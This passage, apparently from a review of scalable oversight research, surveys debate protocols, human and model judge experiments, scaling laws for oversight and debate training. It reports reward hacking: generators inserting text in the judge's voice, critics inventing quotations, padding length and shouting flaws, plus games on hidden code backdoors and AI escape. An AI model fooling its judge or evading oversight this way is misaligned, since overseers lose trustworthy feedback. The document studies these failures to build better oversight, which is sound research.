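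The procedure must then be robust. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and reports which laws the company has broken. The obvious procedure is to ask an expert whether each page shows a violation, and to report a violation if any page does. If only one of 500 pages is incriminating, the prover can clear the company by changing one answer, and 60 checks will find that change 12% of the time. Claims that a code change contains no bugs have the same structure.

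Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against occasional human mistakes, but it doesn't help against a lying prover in this example. With three experts per page, the prover has to change two answers out of 1,500 instead of one out of 500, which is a smaller share, so 60 checks find a changed answer only 8% of the time. Redundancy would help only if many answers each contributed a little to the conclusion, but no other page can replace the incriminating one. Chen and colleagues leave open how to formalise the idea and which realistic oversight tasks are robust.

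The judge also has to know the threshold. In the MNIST experiment, the researchers calculated it from all the answers, which a real judge wouldn't have. For a simple vote, the prover can report the margin. If its record contains 60% "yes" answers and 60 checks find no mistakes, probably no more than 5% of the recorded answers are wrong, so at least 55% are really "yes". A procedure whose questions depend on earlier answers may have no such margin.

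An honest prover can fail too. The theorems allow it to consult the oracle at every step, but if the oracle is a person, the prover will have to predict most of the answers. If 1% of its predictions are wrong, 60 checks will find an error 45% of the time, and the judge will then reject a correct result. The judge could instead make 400 checks and allow up to ten mismatches. This prover would then pass more than 99% of the time, and one with 5% of its answers wrong would fail about 99% of the time.

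None of these checks compares the human answers with the truth, so systematic human error, which Irving identifies as a weak point of debate, is still a problem. If reviewers consistently misread one kind of allergy note, every check will match and the judge will accept the wrong total.

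## When debate helps a weaker judge

The theorems on debate assume that debaters argue as well as possible and that the judge rules correctly on the last disputed point. Researchers have also tested debate with ordinary language models and fallible judges. In the experiments below, the debaters were people or prompted models, and nobody trained a model to win during the study.

### Debates about a hidden text

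The first clear successes came from reading comprehension, where the debaters could read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge could not. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes a 2023 experiment in which his team hired half of New York University's debate team to argue about such stories. The debaters could show the judge verified quotations. Judges were significantly more accurate after a debate than after consultancy, in which a single advocate argued for the right answer half the time. Their confidence also better predicted whether they were right.

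Khan and colleagues got the same result in 2024 with language models as debaters. As the debaters got better at winning, the judges got better at finding the truth. Consultancy showed the opposite trend, but Michael points out that the AI judge in this test was too easy to exploit, because it believed the consultant about 90% of the time.

When the judge can't read the text a question is about, a debater may only have to quote the right passage for debate to help. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. The hospital's engineer is in that position, able to open any part of the code change. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested weaker models as judges and found smaller and less consistent gains on tasks without a hidden text, such as mathematics and coding.

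Consultancy is also a weak standard of comparison. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that when debate beats consultancy, it shows little more than that judges do better hearing both sides than hearing only the wrong side half the time. They ran a small test on 100 school arithmetic problems in which only the debaters had a calculator. Debate gave truthful models a larger advantage over lying ones than any other method they tried. Consultancy did worse than rewarding a model for agreeing with the judge's unaided answer.

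A stricter comparison is open consultancy, in which the model chooses which answer to argue for and usually chooses the right one. Debate then has to help the judge more than an adviser that is already useful.

### Five pairs of models

Elasky and colleagues compared debate with open consultancy on tasks where only the answer key was hidden from the judge. A stronger model wrote an answer and argued for it. In the debates, a second copy of that model acted as critic and chose whether to agree or disagree. Both could win, so the critic didn't need to attack a correct answer. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct after reading the problem, the answer and the arguments.

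The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to infer a rule from examples and produce an exact grid. Because most answers in some settings were correct, a judge that accepted everything could have looked accurate. Elasky and colleagues therefore scored the judge separately on correct and incorrect answers, using

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

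and averaged the two scores. When scoring the incorrect answers, for example, $TP$ is the number the judge rightly rejects, $FP$ is the number of correct answers it rejects, and $FN$ is the number of incorrect answers it accepts. If 70 of 100 answers are correct and the judge accepts them all, its accuracy is 70%. Its $F_1$ is 0.82 on the correct answers and 0 on the incorrect ones, so its average is only 0.41, or 41%.

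The table shows how much this average changed when debate replaced consultancy. The last two columns show how often the judge had checked the answer itself, based on a review of transcripts in which it reached the right verdict.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points (95% interval) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99% | 98% |
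| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped three pairs and had no detectable effect on the other two, although the experiment could have missed a gain of three to five points. The first pair's gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt, and Elasky and colleagues treat this as the more reliable figure. The original prompt told the judge to be sceptical of the generator's defence, which led the smaller judge to reject good answers when there was no critic.

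In the three pairs that benefited, debate lowered the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while its rate of rejecting correct answers stayed about the same. This is useful for training because accepting a wrong answer rewards the generator for a mistake.

### What the critic has to add

All five pairs had a gap between evaluating and generating. The stronger models solved 60–74% of the problems and scored 76–91% when judging answers. The size of this gap did not predict where debate would help. Debate helped where the critic classified answers better than the judge did when the judge saw only the answer. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic was slightly worse than the judge in one and only 0.7 points better in the other.

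The judge also had to check the critic's claims. If a critic says that a program fails when its input is an empty list, the judge can work through the program with an empty list to find out whether this is true. It learns very little by merely noting that the two models disagree. In the two pairs without a gain, Elasky and colleagues saw judges merely note the disagreement and check less once a critic was present.

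This explanation is a hypothesis, since it is based on only five pairs. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the results can't show which one matters more, or whether both reflect the models' limited general ability. The first condition also follows partly from arithmetic. In the three successful pairs, judges who saw the critic's view scored within three points of the critic, so the gain from debate had to be close to the critic's original lead over the judge.

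Using the critic's verdict directly would therefore have worked about as well in these pairs. Developers might still want a judge in case the critic is dishonest, but none of these critics was told to deceive. The experiment shows that a weak judge can use the help of a better-informed critic that is trying to be right, but not how well the judge would resist a dishonest one.

A critic helps less when the judge is stronger. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35-billion-parameter judge in the first pair with the 122-billion-parameter model, the judge's score with consultancy rose from 69% to 81%, while its score with debate stayed at about 84%, so the gain from debate fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points. On these programming problems, the smaller judge with a critic scored slightly higher than the larger judge without one.

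Elasky and colleagues also removed the rebuttals, so the judge saw only the answer and the critic's first message. This made no measurable difference, and in the successful pairs the judge reached the same verdict on 94–99% of problems. More argument from the generator's side did not help the way a critic did. Adding a second consultant, with its own answer, did not significantly raise the score in one pair and lowered it by 5.6 points in another.

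The lack of benefit from rebuttals is consistent with the theory of debate, in which extra rounds help by narrowing a large claim until the judge can check it. An input on which a program fails is already small enough to check. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also found that extra turns made no difference, and suggest that their problems may have been too simple to need them. A dispute about the hospital's whole system might need more rounds.

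The hospital could test both conditions before relying on a critic. It could plant bugs in old code, measure how often the critic and the engineer each find them when working alone, and see whether the engineer tests the critic's reports or just accepts them.

### Human judges who start with an opinion

Human judges often have a view before the debate begins. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it. Both groups judged factual claims about the disease, such as the claim that cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o with reference sources that the judges didn't have.

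Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in 448 debates, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in 448 consultancies. Judges who accepted the consensus finished at 71.1% with debate and 56.0% with consultancy. Sceptics finished at 69.0% and 64.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Debate therefore didn't depend on judges starting with the mainstream view, but it was clearly better than consultancy only for those who did.

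Much of that advantage came from consultants persuading judges to give up right answers. In 140 of the sessions, a consultant argued for a false answer to a judge who had started with the right one, and only 49% of these judges kept it. Such sessions were common because Rahman and colleagues assigned the consultant's side at random. A model free to choose would argue for false answers less often, so the comparison probably overstates how much debate would add in ordinary use.

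In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 10 pairs of true and false statements on each of 10 topics that few people know much about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). For each pair, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, in three turns of at most 100 words.

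About half of the human judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed, for example, is more likely to accept a false statement about American policy on them. The study collected 507 human judgements across five conditions, and each person judged only one session. In one condition, the question after the debate was about a related statement instead of the one debated.

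| Condition | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, measured before a group discussion | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, measured before a discussion with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| Debate, group decides by majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, group decides by vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

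Only the gain in the main debate condition and the two gains with voting were statistically significant after Carro and colleagues corrected for multiple tests. The 16.3-point gain in the main condition may overstate the benefit, because that group happened to start well below chance. The two groups that later held discussions gained 11.0 and 3.8 points from reading the same kind of debate.

The final scores in the main debate and consultancy conditions differ by 8.9 points. If the groups contained 92 and 80 people, as the percentages suggest, a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. Debate probably helped these judges, but this experiment can't measure precisely how much. An accuracy of 57.6% on questions with two possible answers is much too low to rely on a single verdict.

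The voting results come from regrouping answers that judges had already given. Weighted voting gives more influence to judges who say they are more confident. This works if confidence tracks accuracy, which it did to some extent. In the combined debate and discussion groups, judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the sample. If there were 72 voting groups, as the percentages suggest, weighted voting reached the right answer in just two more groups than a plain majority vote. Adding discussion to debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% without discussion and 62.2% with it.

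### Why model judges gave mixed results

Carro and colleagues ran the same debates with language models as judges. They assigned some judges no belief and told others to hold a general belief about the topic. This belief was true for half of the second group and false for the other half, which brought average accuracy before the debate close to 50%.

| Judge | No assigned belief, before and after debate | Assigned beliefs, before and after debate |
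|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |

The significant changes were gains for GPT-5.2 without an assigned belief and for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro with one. Debate sometimes strengthened a false belief. Among judges assigned a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% afterwards, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These figures may partly measure how each model follows instructions, because the prompt told judges to answer from the assigned point of view but also to change their minds if the debate gave them good enough reasons.

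Elasky and colleagues' two conditions explain some of the pattern. The larger models probably knew many of the facts already, so they had less to learn from the debaters than the human judges did. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, also had room to improve, but its accuracy without an assigned belief fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, perhaps because it couldn't evaluate the arguments. Carro and colleagues can't confirm this explanation because they didn't measure how often their judges checked claims. The explanation also doesn't show why the accuracy of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, which was almost the same at the start, moved in opposite directions.

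The two studies also gave judges different kinds of help. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, the critic could agree with a correct answer, so its position was informative even before it gave a reason. Carro and colleagues always assigned one debater to the false statement, so their judges could learn only from the quality of the arguments, and an equally capable model was arguing for the wrong side. Elasky and colleagues say that their test of whether a critic will help does not transfer cleanly to debates with assigned positions.

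Rahman and colleagues had more success with model judges. Judges given backgrounds and beliefs resembling those of particular people reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 69.8% for judges without a persona. Carro and colleagues suggest that the difference between the two studies' results may depend on how strongly an assigned belief overrides what a model already knows.

Adding more model judges didn't reliably help. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three, as we would expect if the judges share errors. Discussion could even make judgments worse. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge that alone had the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a judge that alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 18% of the time. Requiring the panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

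Panels that mixed different models did better, and discussion raised the accuracy of those with seven members from 58.3% to 64.3%. In these panels, a minority with the wrong answer was more likely to change its mind than a minority with the right one. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the benefit may not come from using different models. For people, Carro and colleagues' results favour collecting separate votes over discussion, and separate votes would also be easier for a hospital to organise.

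### When style affects the verdict

An opponent is supposed to expose a misleading argument, but judges may still respond to how an argument sounds. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with debates about four detective stories. One model accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The judges hadn't read the stories, so they relied on the debaters' account of the evidence.

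Liu and colleagues prepared 68 debates. In 64 of them, one side used a style of argument designed to exploit a common human bias, such as a tendency to favour longer answers. That side accused the culprit in some debates and the innocent suspect in others. Each of 369 participants read one debate and chose a suspect.

On average, these styles shifted judgements by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The shift is measured from a neutral debate, so switching the style from one side to the other would change the result by about 17 points. No single style had a statistically significant effect, though all four estimates were between 7 and 11 points.

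The effect is large compared with the benefit of debate in Carro and colleagues' experiment. If a dishonest debater could move 8.6% of judgements in that setting too, accuracy would fall from 57.6% to 49%, about the same as guessing. This comparison is rough because the tasks are different. Liu and colleagues also selected the debates for effectiveness, keeping a manipulated debate only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six language models in the intended direction and none in the other. The size of the effect is therefore weak evidence of how often debaters would use such styles without instructions, though training against a judge could select for them in a similar way.

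Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an effect of speaking order. But each story had a fixed speaking order, and this side went first in two stories and second in the other two. The two stories in which it went first may have been easier, and four stories are too few to rule this out.

Recognising the manipulation seemed to help. The 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, while the others chose it 63%. Participants whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. These people may have been better judges to begin with, so researchers would still need to test whether telling judges to focus on evidence improves their verdicts.

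### When checking makes people more confident in a wrong answer

In debate, the judge at least hears an opposing case, but much everyday review starts with a single answer from a system the reviewer believes is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Confirmation Bias* with 106 freelancers and 48 difficult two-choice questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban.

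Participants first gave their own estimate, then read GPT-4's answer, knowing it was usually but not always correct. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research.

The guidance didn't help. Participants who received it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't. Anyone who accepted every answer from GPT-4 would have been right 75% of the time. Experts thought only 39% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert to the correct answer, so better guidance might have helped.

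Doing research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer when it was wrong, although less so than when it was right. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer and took this as support for it. The hospital's engineer could make the same mistake after a short search finds no bugs.

An earlier test by Recchia and colleagues included a very short debate, with one argument for each answer. GPT-3.5 alone answered 75% of the questions correctly. People who could talk to it answered 69% correctly, and those who also saw the arguments answered 73% correctly. The arguments may have helped a little, but people who saw them still did no better than the model alone.

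Recchia and colleagues also offer another explanation for the early sandwiching result of Bowman and colleagues, in which people and a model together outperformed either alone on exam questions. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. Suppose people know 43% of the answers and guess among four options otherwise. They will score 57%, which matches the result for people alone. If they instead accept the answers of a model that is right 66% of the time on the questions they don't know, they will score

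$$0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.66 \approx 0.81$$

This is more than the 75% that Bowman and colleagues observed, and it doesn't require anyone to find a mistake in the model's reasoning. The model would probably do worse on the questions people don't know, so the true figure for this strategy would be lower. The transcripts support the explanation, since participants had shorter conversations with the model on questions they got right. This pattern didn't appear on the task with long stories, where time limits kept people from knowing many of the answers themselves.

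This strategy stops being oversight as the questions get harder, because the person accepts more of the answers without checking. Recchia and colleagues therefore recommend open consultancy as a baseline. They knew of no public test in which an oversight method had beaten it with human judges and a frontier model as the consultant. Rahman and Carro and their colleagues found gains for human judges over consultants with assigned positions, which doesn't show that a method can beat open consultancy.

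### As the difference in capability grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how oversight changes as the system being overseen becomes more capable than its overseer. They treated oversight as a game between the two and gave each model Elo ratings, which come from chess and predict how often one player will beat another. If the overseer's rating in a game is $E_G$ and its opponent's is $E_H$, the overseer's chance of winning is

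$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

An overseer has a 50% chance of winning against an opponent with an equal rating, and a 9% chance against one rated 400 points higher. Engels and colleagues had many pairs of models play four games and calculated separate ratings for each role. They then fitted lines relating these ratings to each model's general Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better response.

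The lines give an estimate of how well nested oversight would work, where each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger successor. The table shows the estimated chance that every step succeeds when the final system is 400 general Elo points above the first overseer, using the number of steps that maximizes that chance.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent through discussion and voting | 13.5% |
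| Debate | Choose the correct side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a deliberately hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Success generally falls further as the difference grows. Debate's estimated success rate of 51.7% is barely above chance, since a judge who picks a side at random will be right half the time. Random play almost never wins the other games, so debate's much higher score in the table does not show that it is the safest method.

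The fitted lines show more clearly what changes with capability. More capable judges did better in debate. Debaters didn't win more often overall as they became more capable, as we would expect when the models on both sides are equally capable. In Backdoor Code, attackers improved faster with capability than overseers did, because stronger attackers more often produced a hidden fault that worked. Their working faults were no harder to notice than those of weaker attackers.

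A difference of 400 general Elo points means that people are expected to prefer the stronger model's response about 91% of the time. It does not directly measure how well either model can deceive, find mistakes or judge an argument, and the same 400 points can correspond to a large difference in one game and almost none in another. Votes may also reflect style, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that Chatbot Arena is an imperfect measure of general ability.

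Whether intermediate steps help depends on how much the game favours the overseer. Suppose each general point adds one game point in either role, and an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an opponent of the same general ability. Overseeing a system 400 general points stronger succeeds 50% of the time in one step. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time, so both succeed 58% of the time. If the overseer has no such advantage, one step succeeds 9% of the time, and two steps both succeed 6% of the time.

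Engels and colleagues didn't run any of these chains. They extrapolated from single games in which they had told the models to deceive, and assumed that the fitted lines continue without levelling off. Multiplying the chances also assumes that the steps are independent.

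## What happens when models are trained against the judge

A judge that is accurate on a fixed test set of answers may still be unsafe to train against. The test measures how the judge handles answers the generator gives now, but training makes any highly rewarded kind of answer more common, including kinds too rare to appear in the test.

Suppose a generator is right 60% of the time. The judge gives correct answers an average reward of 0.9 and ordinary wrong answers 0.1. One answer in 10,000 is wrong but contains a phrase that makes the judge accept anything, so it gets a reward of 1. The judge is right about 90% of the time, and a test of 1,000 answers will probably contain no example of the phrase. A simple model of training multiplies the frequency of each kind of answer by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is its reward and $\beta$ grows with the amount of training, then rescales the frequencies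 to add up to 100%.

| Amount of training, $\beta$ | 0 | 5 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60% | 99% | 98% | 21% | 0.2% |
| Average reward | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Accuracy rises at first as ordinary wrong answers disappear, then collapses as the phrase comes to dominate the answers. Reward rises throughout, and a developer without the true answers sees only the reward.

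### Competition mathematics with a weaker judge

Early work on training debaters tested whether the training made judges more accurate. An attempt in 2023 found no significant gain, but Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported one in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. In both studies, the debaters argued over reading-comprehension questions with two possible answers, and half the time they had to defend the wrong one.

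In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) instead asked whether debate improves the answers a model learns to give. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model's judgments supply the reward. The generator was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers never updated. The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems itself. The generator started slightly below that and soon passed it.

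The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. Kenton and colleagues compared three kinds of training:

- Without a critic, the judge reads the generator's solution and decides whether the final answer is correct.
- With debate, the same model also plays a critic, which reads the solution and writes a critique. The judge then reads both.
- With true answers as the reward, a program checks the final answer and no judge takes part.

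The judge votes eight times on each solution. If six votes accept it, the generator earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. In the first two kinds of training, the researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares its verdicts with the truth:

$$\text{MCC} = (a-b)\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{q\,(1-q)}}$$

Here $a$ is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and $b$ is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Of all answers, $p$ is the share that are correct, and $q$ is the share that the judge accepts. The coefficient is 1 when the verdicts are perfect and about 0 when they are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 700 of 1,000 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 630 of those and 60 of the wrong ones. The coefficient is then 0.69. If the generator's mistakes become more persuasive, so that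 the judge accepts 665 correct answers and 240 wrong ones, the coefficient falls to 0.23. The average reward rises from 0.69 to 0.91, although the generator is no more accurate.

In training without a critic, reward kept rising while the judge's coefficient steadily fell, and accuracy peaked early and then declined. With debate, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

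| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.63% |
| Judge, with debate | 74.74% |
| True answers | 77.30% |

Debate therefore closed 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with true answers:

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 0.45$$

The gain at the peak is only about two percentage points, and Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important. A developer could get the 72.63% only by stopping training at the right moment, and identifying that moment requires true answers. Stopping late does much less harm with debate.

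The evidence comes from three training runs without a critic, four with debate and one with true answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but warn that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They also cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the generator. Slower learning could account for some of the delay in reward hacking, though the later experiments with a weaker judge suggest debate itself also contributed.

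### How the generator fooled the judge

Without a critic, the generator learned to insert comments in the voice of the judge or an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60% almost all did. The judge's own written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Tricks like these work on almost any problem. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the data, skill at convincing the judge carried over to unseen problems better than skill at solving problems did. So training on a few tasks where the judge is easy to fool could damage a model's behaviour on many others.

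Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster reward hacking. Making the generator write short numbered steps, which the judge could check one at a time, lowered the peak and made the later decline worse. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the format took effort away from the mathematics. Splitting an answer into small steps evidently doesn't protect a judge if the generator can learn to make those steps persuasive.

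### A critic that wins almost every debate

The critic can exploit the judge too. In preliminary runs with no limit on critique length, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost all problems, because the judge favoured long arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that accuracy then collapsed. When the generator loses whatever it writes, correct and incorrect solutions earn nearly the same reward, so it learns little.

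The researchers restored the balance by penalising critiques that exceeded a word limit. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words gave similar results, and the critic could still reason privately at any length. The limit also restricts honest critics. In the hospital's system, a critic might be able to name a line that mishandles a time zone in 150 words, but not to explain a fault caused by ten files interacting.

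Part of the critic's advantage comes from moving second, because it can adapt its attack to the solution, while the generator has to write something that will survive any attack. Brown-Cohen and Kenton partly welcome this advantage, because developers would keep only the generator's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They would even accept a critic that lies, as long as its attacks lead to better answers.

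In the transcripts, some prompts told the critic to confirm correct solutions. Early in training, it often conceded that a solution was correct. Later it rarely did, and it quibbled over the wording of problems whichever prompt it had received. It also claimed, in bold text and capitals, that solutions contained catastrophic flaws.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that rewarding bad behaviour by mistake could make a model behave worse in general, for example by teaching a coding agent that the end justifies the means. The same concern applies to the critic, because it shares its weights with the generator that developers plan to use. Kenton and colleagues leave the effect of debate training on deception to future work.

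### A weaker judge and one more turn

To test how much debate can compensate for a poor judge, Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. The judge degraded fastest without a critic, more slowly with one, and most slowly when the generator could also reply to the critique. Accuracy was lowest without a critic and highest with the reply. Training against the weakened judge with both a critique and a reply produced a generator nearly as accurate as training against the normal judge with only a critique.

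The reply made no difference with the normal judge. Elasky and colleagues also found no benefit from rebuttals, but they used untrained debaters and leave open whether rebuttals help during training. An untrained critic has little practice at bluffing, so a rebuttal may have less to correct.

With the weakened judge, the critic learned to invent quotations from the solution and to claim that the generator had misread the problem. The generator replied with capital letters and accusations. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics when it saw a reply, and its verdicts were better, even though neither side behaved as proponents of debate hope.

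### Two experiments that point elsewhere

A concurrent experiment, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, trained the open model Qwen3-30B on easier competition mathematics. With a weak judge, Llama 3.1 8B, debate produced a generator that was more accurate than one trained without a critic but less accurate than one trained with true answers. However, the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. In a longer version of the debate, the critic agreed with the solution at first, then attacked it in the last turn, when the generator could no longer reply.

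Accuracy can rise even as the judge gets worse, because training depends on the difference in reward between correct and wrong answers.

| | Harsh judge | Credulous judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts correct answers | 20% | 95% |
| Accepts wrong answers | 5% | 98% |
| Verdicts that are right | 35% | 76% |
| Answers that training favours | Correct | Wrong |

The harsh judge is usually wrong, but it still gives a correct answer four times as much reward as an incorrect one. The credulous judge is right far more often, yet training against it makes the generator worse. In the Qwen experiment, the critic made the judge harsher, while Kenton and colleagues' generator, which had no critic, made its judge more credulous. A harsh judge may be tolerable in training, but it would be little use for approving finished work.

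Researchers at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, asked which player needs the training. They approximated training by sampling many answers and favouring those that did best with the judge. If $N$ answers are ranked from worst to best, picking the best of $n$ random draws selects the answer at rank $i$ with probability

$$\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^n$$

When there are 50 answers, the top one is chosen 2% of the time with one draw and 18% of the time with ten. The researchers applied the same method to the critic, favouring the critiques that hurt the generator most. A full debate required about 52,500 model calls per question, so they used only 28 questions, on programming, visual puzzles and proofs in Lean. The debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the judge was a weaker open model.

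On the programming questions, selecting answers with the judge alone raised the generator's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding an ordinary prompted critic prevented this, but selecting stronger critiques made almost no further difference on average. Adding a rebuttal helped with programming and puzzles but reduced accuracy on the Lean proofs, where letting the generator think for longer worked better than debate.

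A critic that wins more often may be no more truthful. In one example, a program had to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point in a network. The stronger critique used the example of a centre point with two neighbours. It pointed out that the program gave 6 and claimed that the right value was 4, and the judge gave the program no chance of being correct. The program was wrong, but the critique's value was wrong too. The right value is 5, because one step reaches the first neighbour and getting from there to the other takes four more on average.

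Kenton and colleagues came to a different conclusion about training the critic. In their preliminary runs, using a critic that never learned worked no better than using no critic. Several differences between the designs could have contributed to the disagreement, but no experiment has varied them one at a time.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Qwen experiment | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the models improve | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Selection among samples |
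| Critic's hidden reasoning | Unlimited | At most 768 tokens | None |
| Length of a critique | 50 to 150 words | At most 768 tokens | One to three paragraphs |
| Room to improve at the start | Substantial | Little, without the cap on reasoning | Substantial, on selected questions |

Differences in how far each method can search most plausibly explain the dispute over training the critic. A model trained with reinforcement learning can find a trick on one problem and reuse it on thousands, whereas selection can only choose among answers the model already gives to the current question. An untrained critic and a fixed judge together form a fixed source of reward, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong enough training will find the flaws in any such source. The selection experiment may have stopped before its generator learned to beat the fixed critic. It also averaged over many critiques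 even when it didn't select the strongest, and a follow-up analysis attributes most of the critic's benefit to this averaging. The researchers say their results don't settle whether training the critic helps.

Length limits probably explain part of the contrast with the Qwen experiment, because Kenton and colleagues' own critic took over when its length wasn't limited. They emphasise another difference: Qwen had already nearly mastered its problems, both as generator and as judge. They think this is why the Qwen researchers restricted its reasoning. The Qwen experiment also reported each result from a single training run, so chance could account for some of the difference.

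### What a safety argument would still need

Buhl and colleagues sketch how an AI company could argue that a research agent trained through debate is safe to use. The agent works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours at a time and returns a research report, and the company then resets the data centre. The main danger they consider is that the agent sabotages research with false results.

The argument first needs a trustworthy judge. Buhl and colleagues assume that a model will imitate human judges during training, so they have to limit the human judges' consistent errors and the model's errors in imitating them. Random errors should average out. A company could measure consistent errors in mathematics, but the results may not carry over to questions without known answers. The judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment remained reliable on problems with a single correct answer, but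 the critic learned to sway it even on those. Holland and colleagues show in theory that a correct verdict does not control everything else a debate conveys to the judge.

Training must also converge on good play, where neither debater could gain much by changing its strategy. Kenton and colleagues tested for this by pitting each player against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. Both players seemed to stop improving by about 40% of the way through training, without going in cycles. But accuracy settled more than two points below the level reached with true answers, so stable training doesn't prove that the models have learned everything they could.

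In a further experiment, a critic trained on true labels learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. This suggests one obstacle to debate, which can't make full use of what a critic has learned if the judge doesn't respond to it.

The protocol also matters. Buhl and colleagues chose prover–estimator debate, which is meant to stop obfuscated arguments from winning. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models with this protocol on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives, even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

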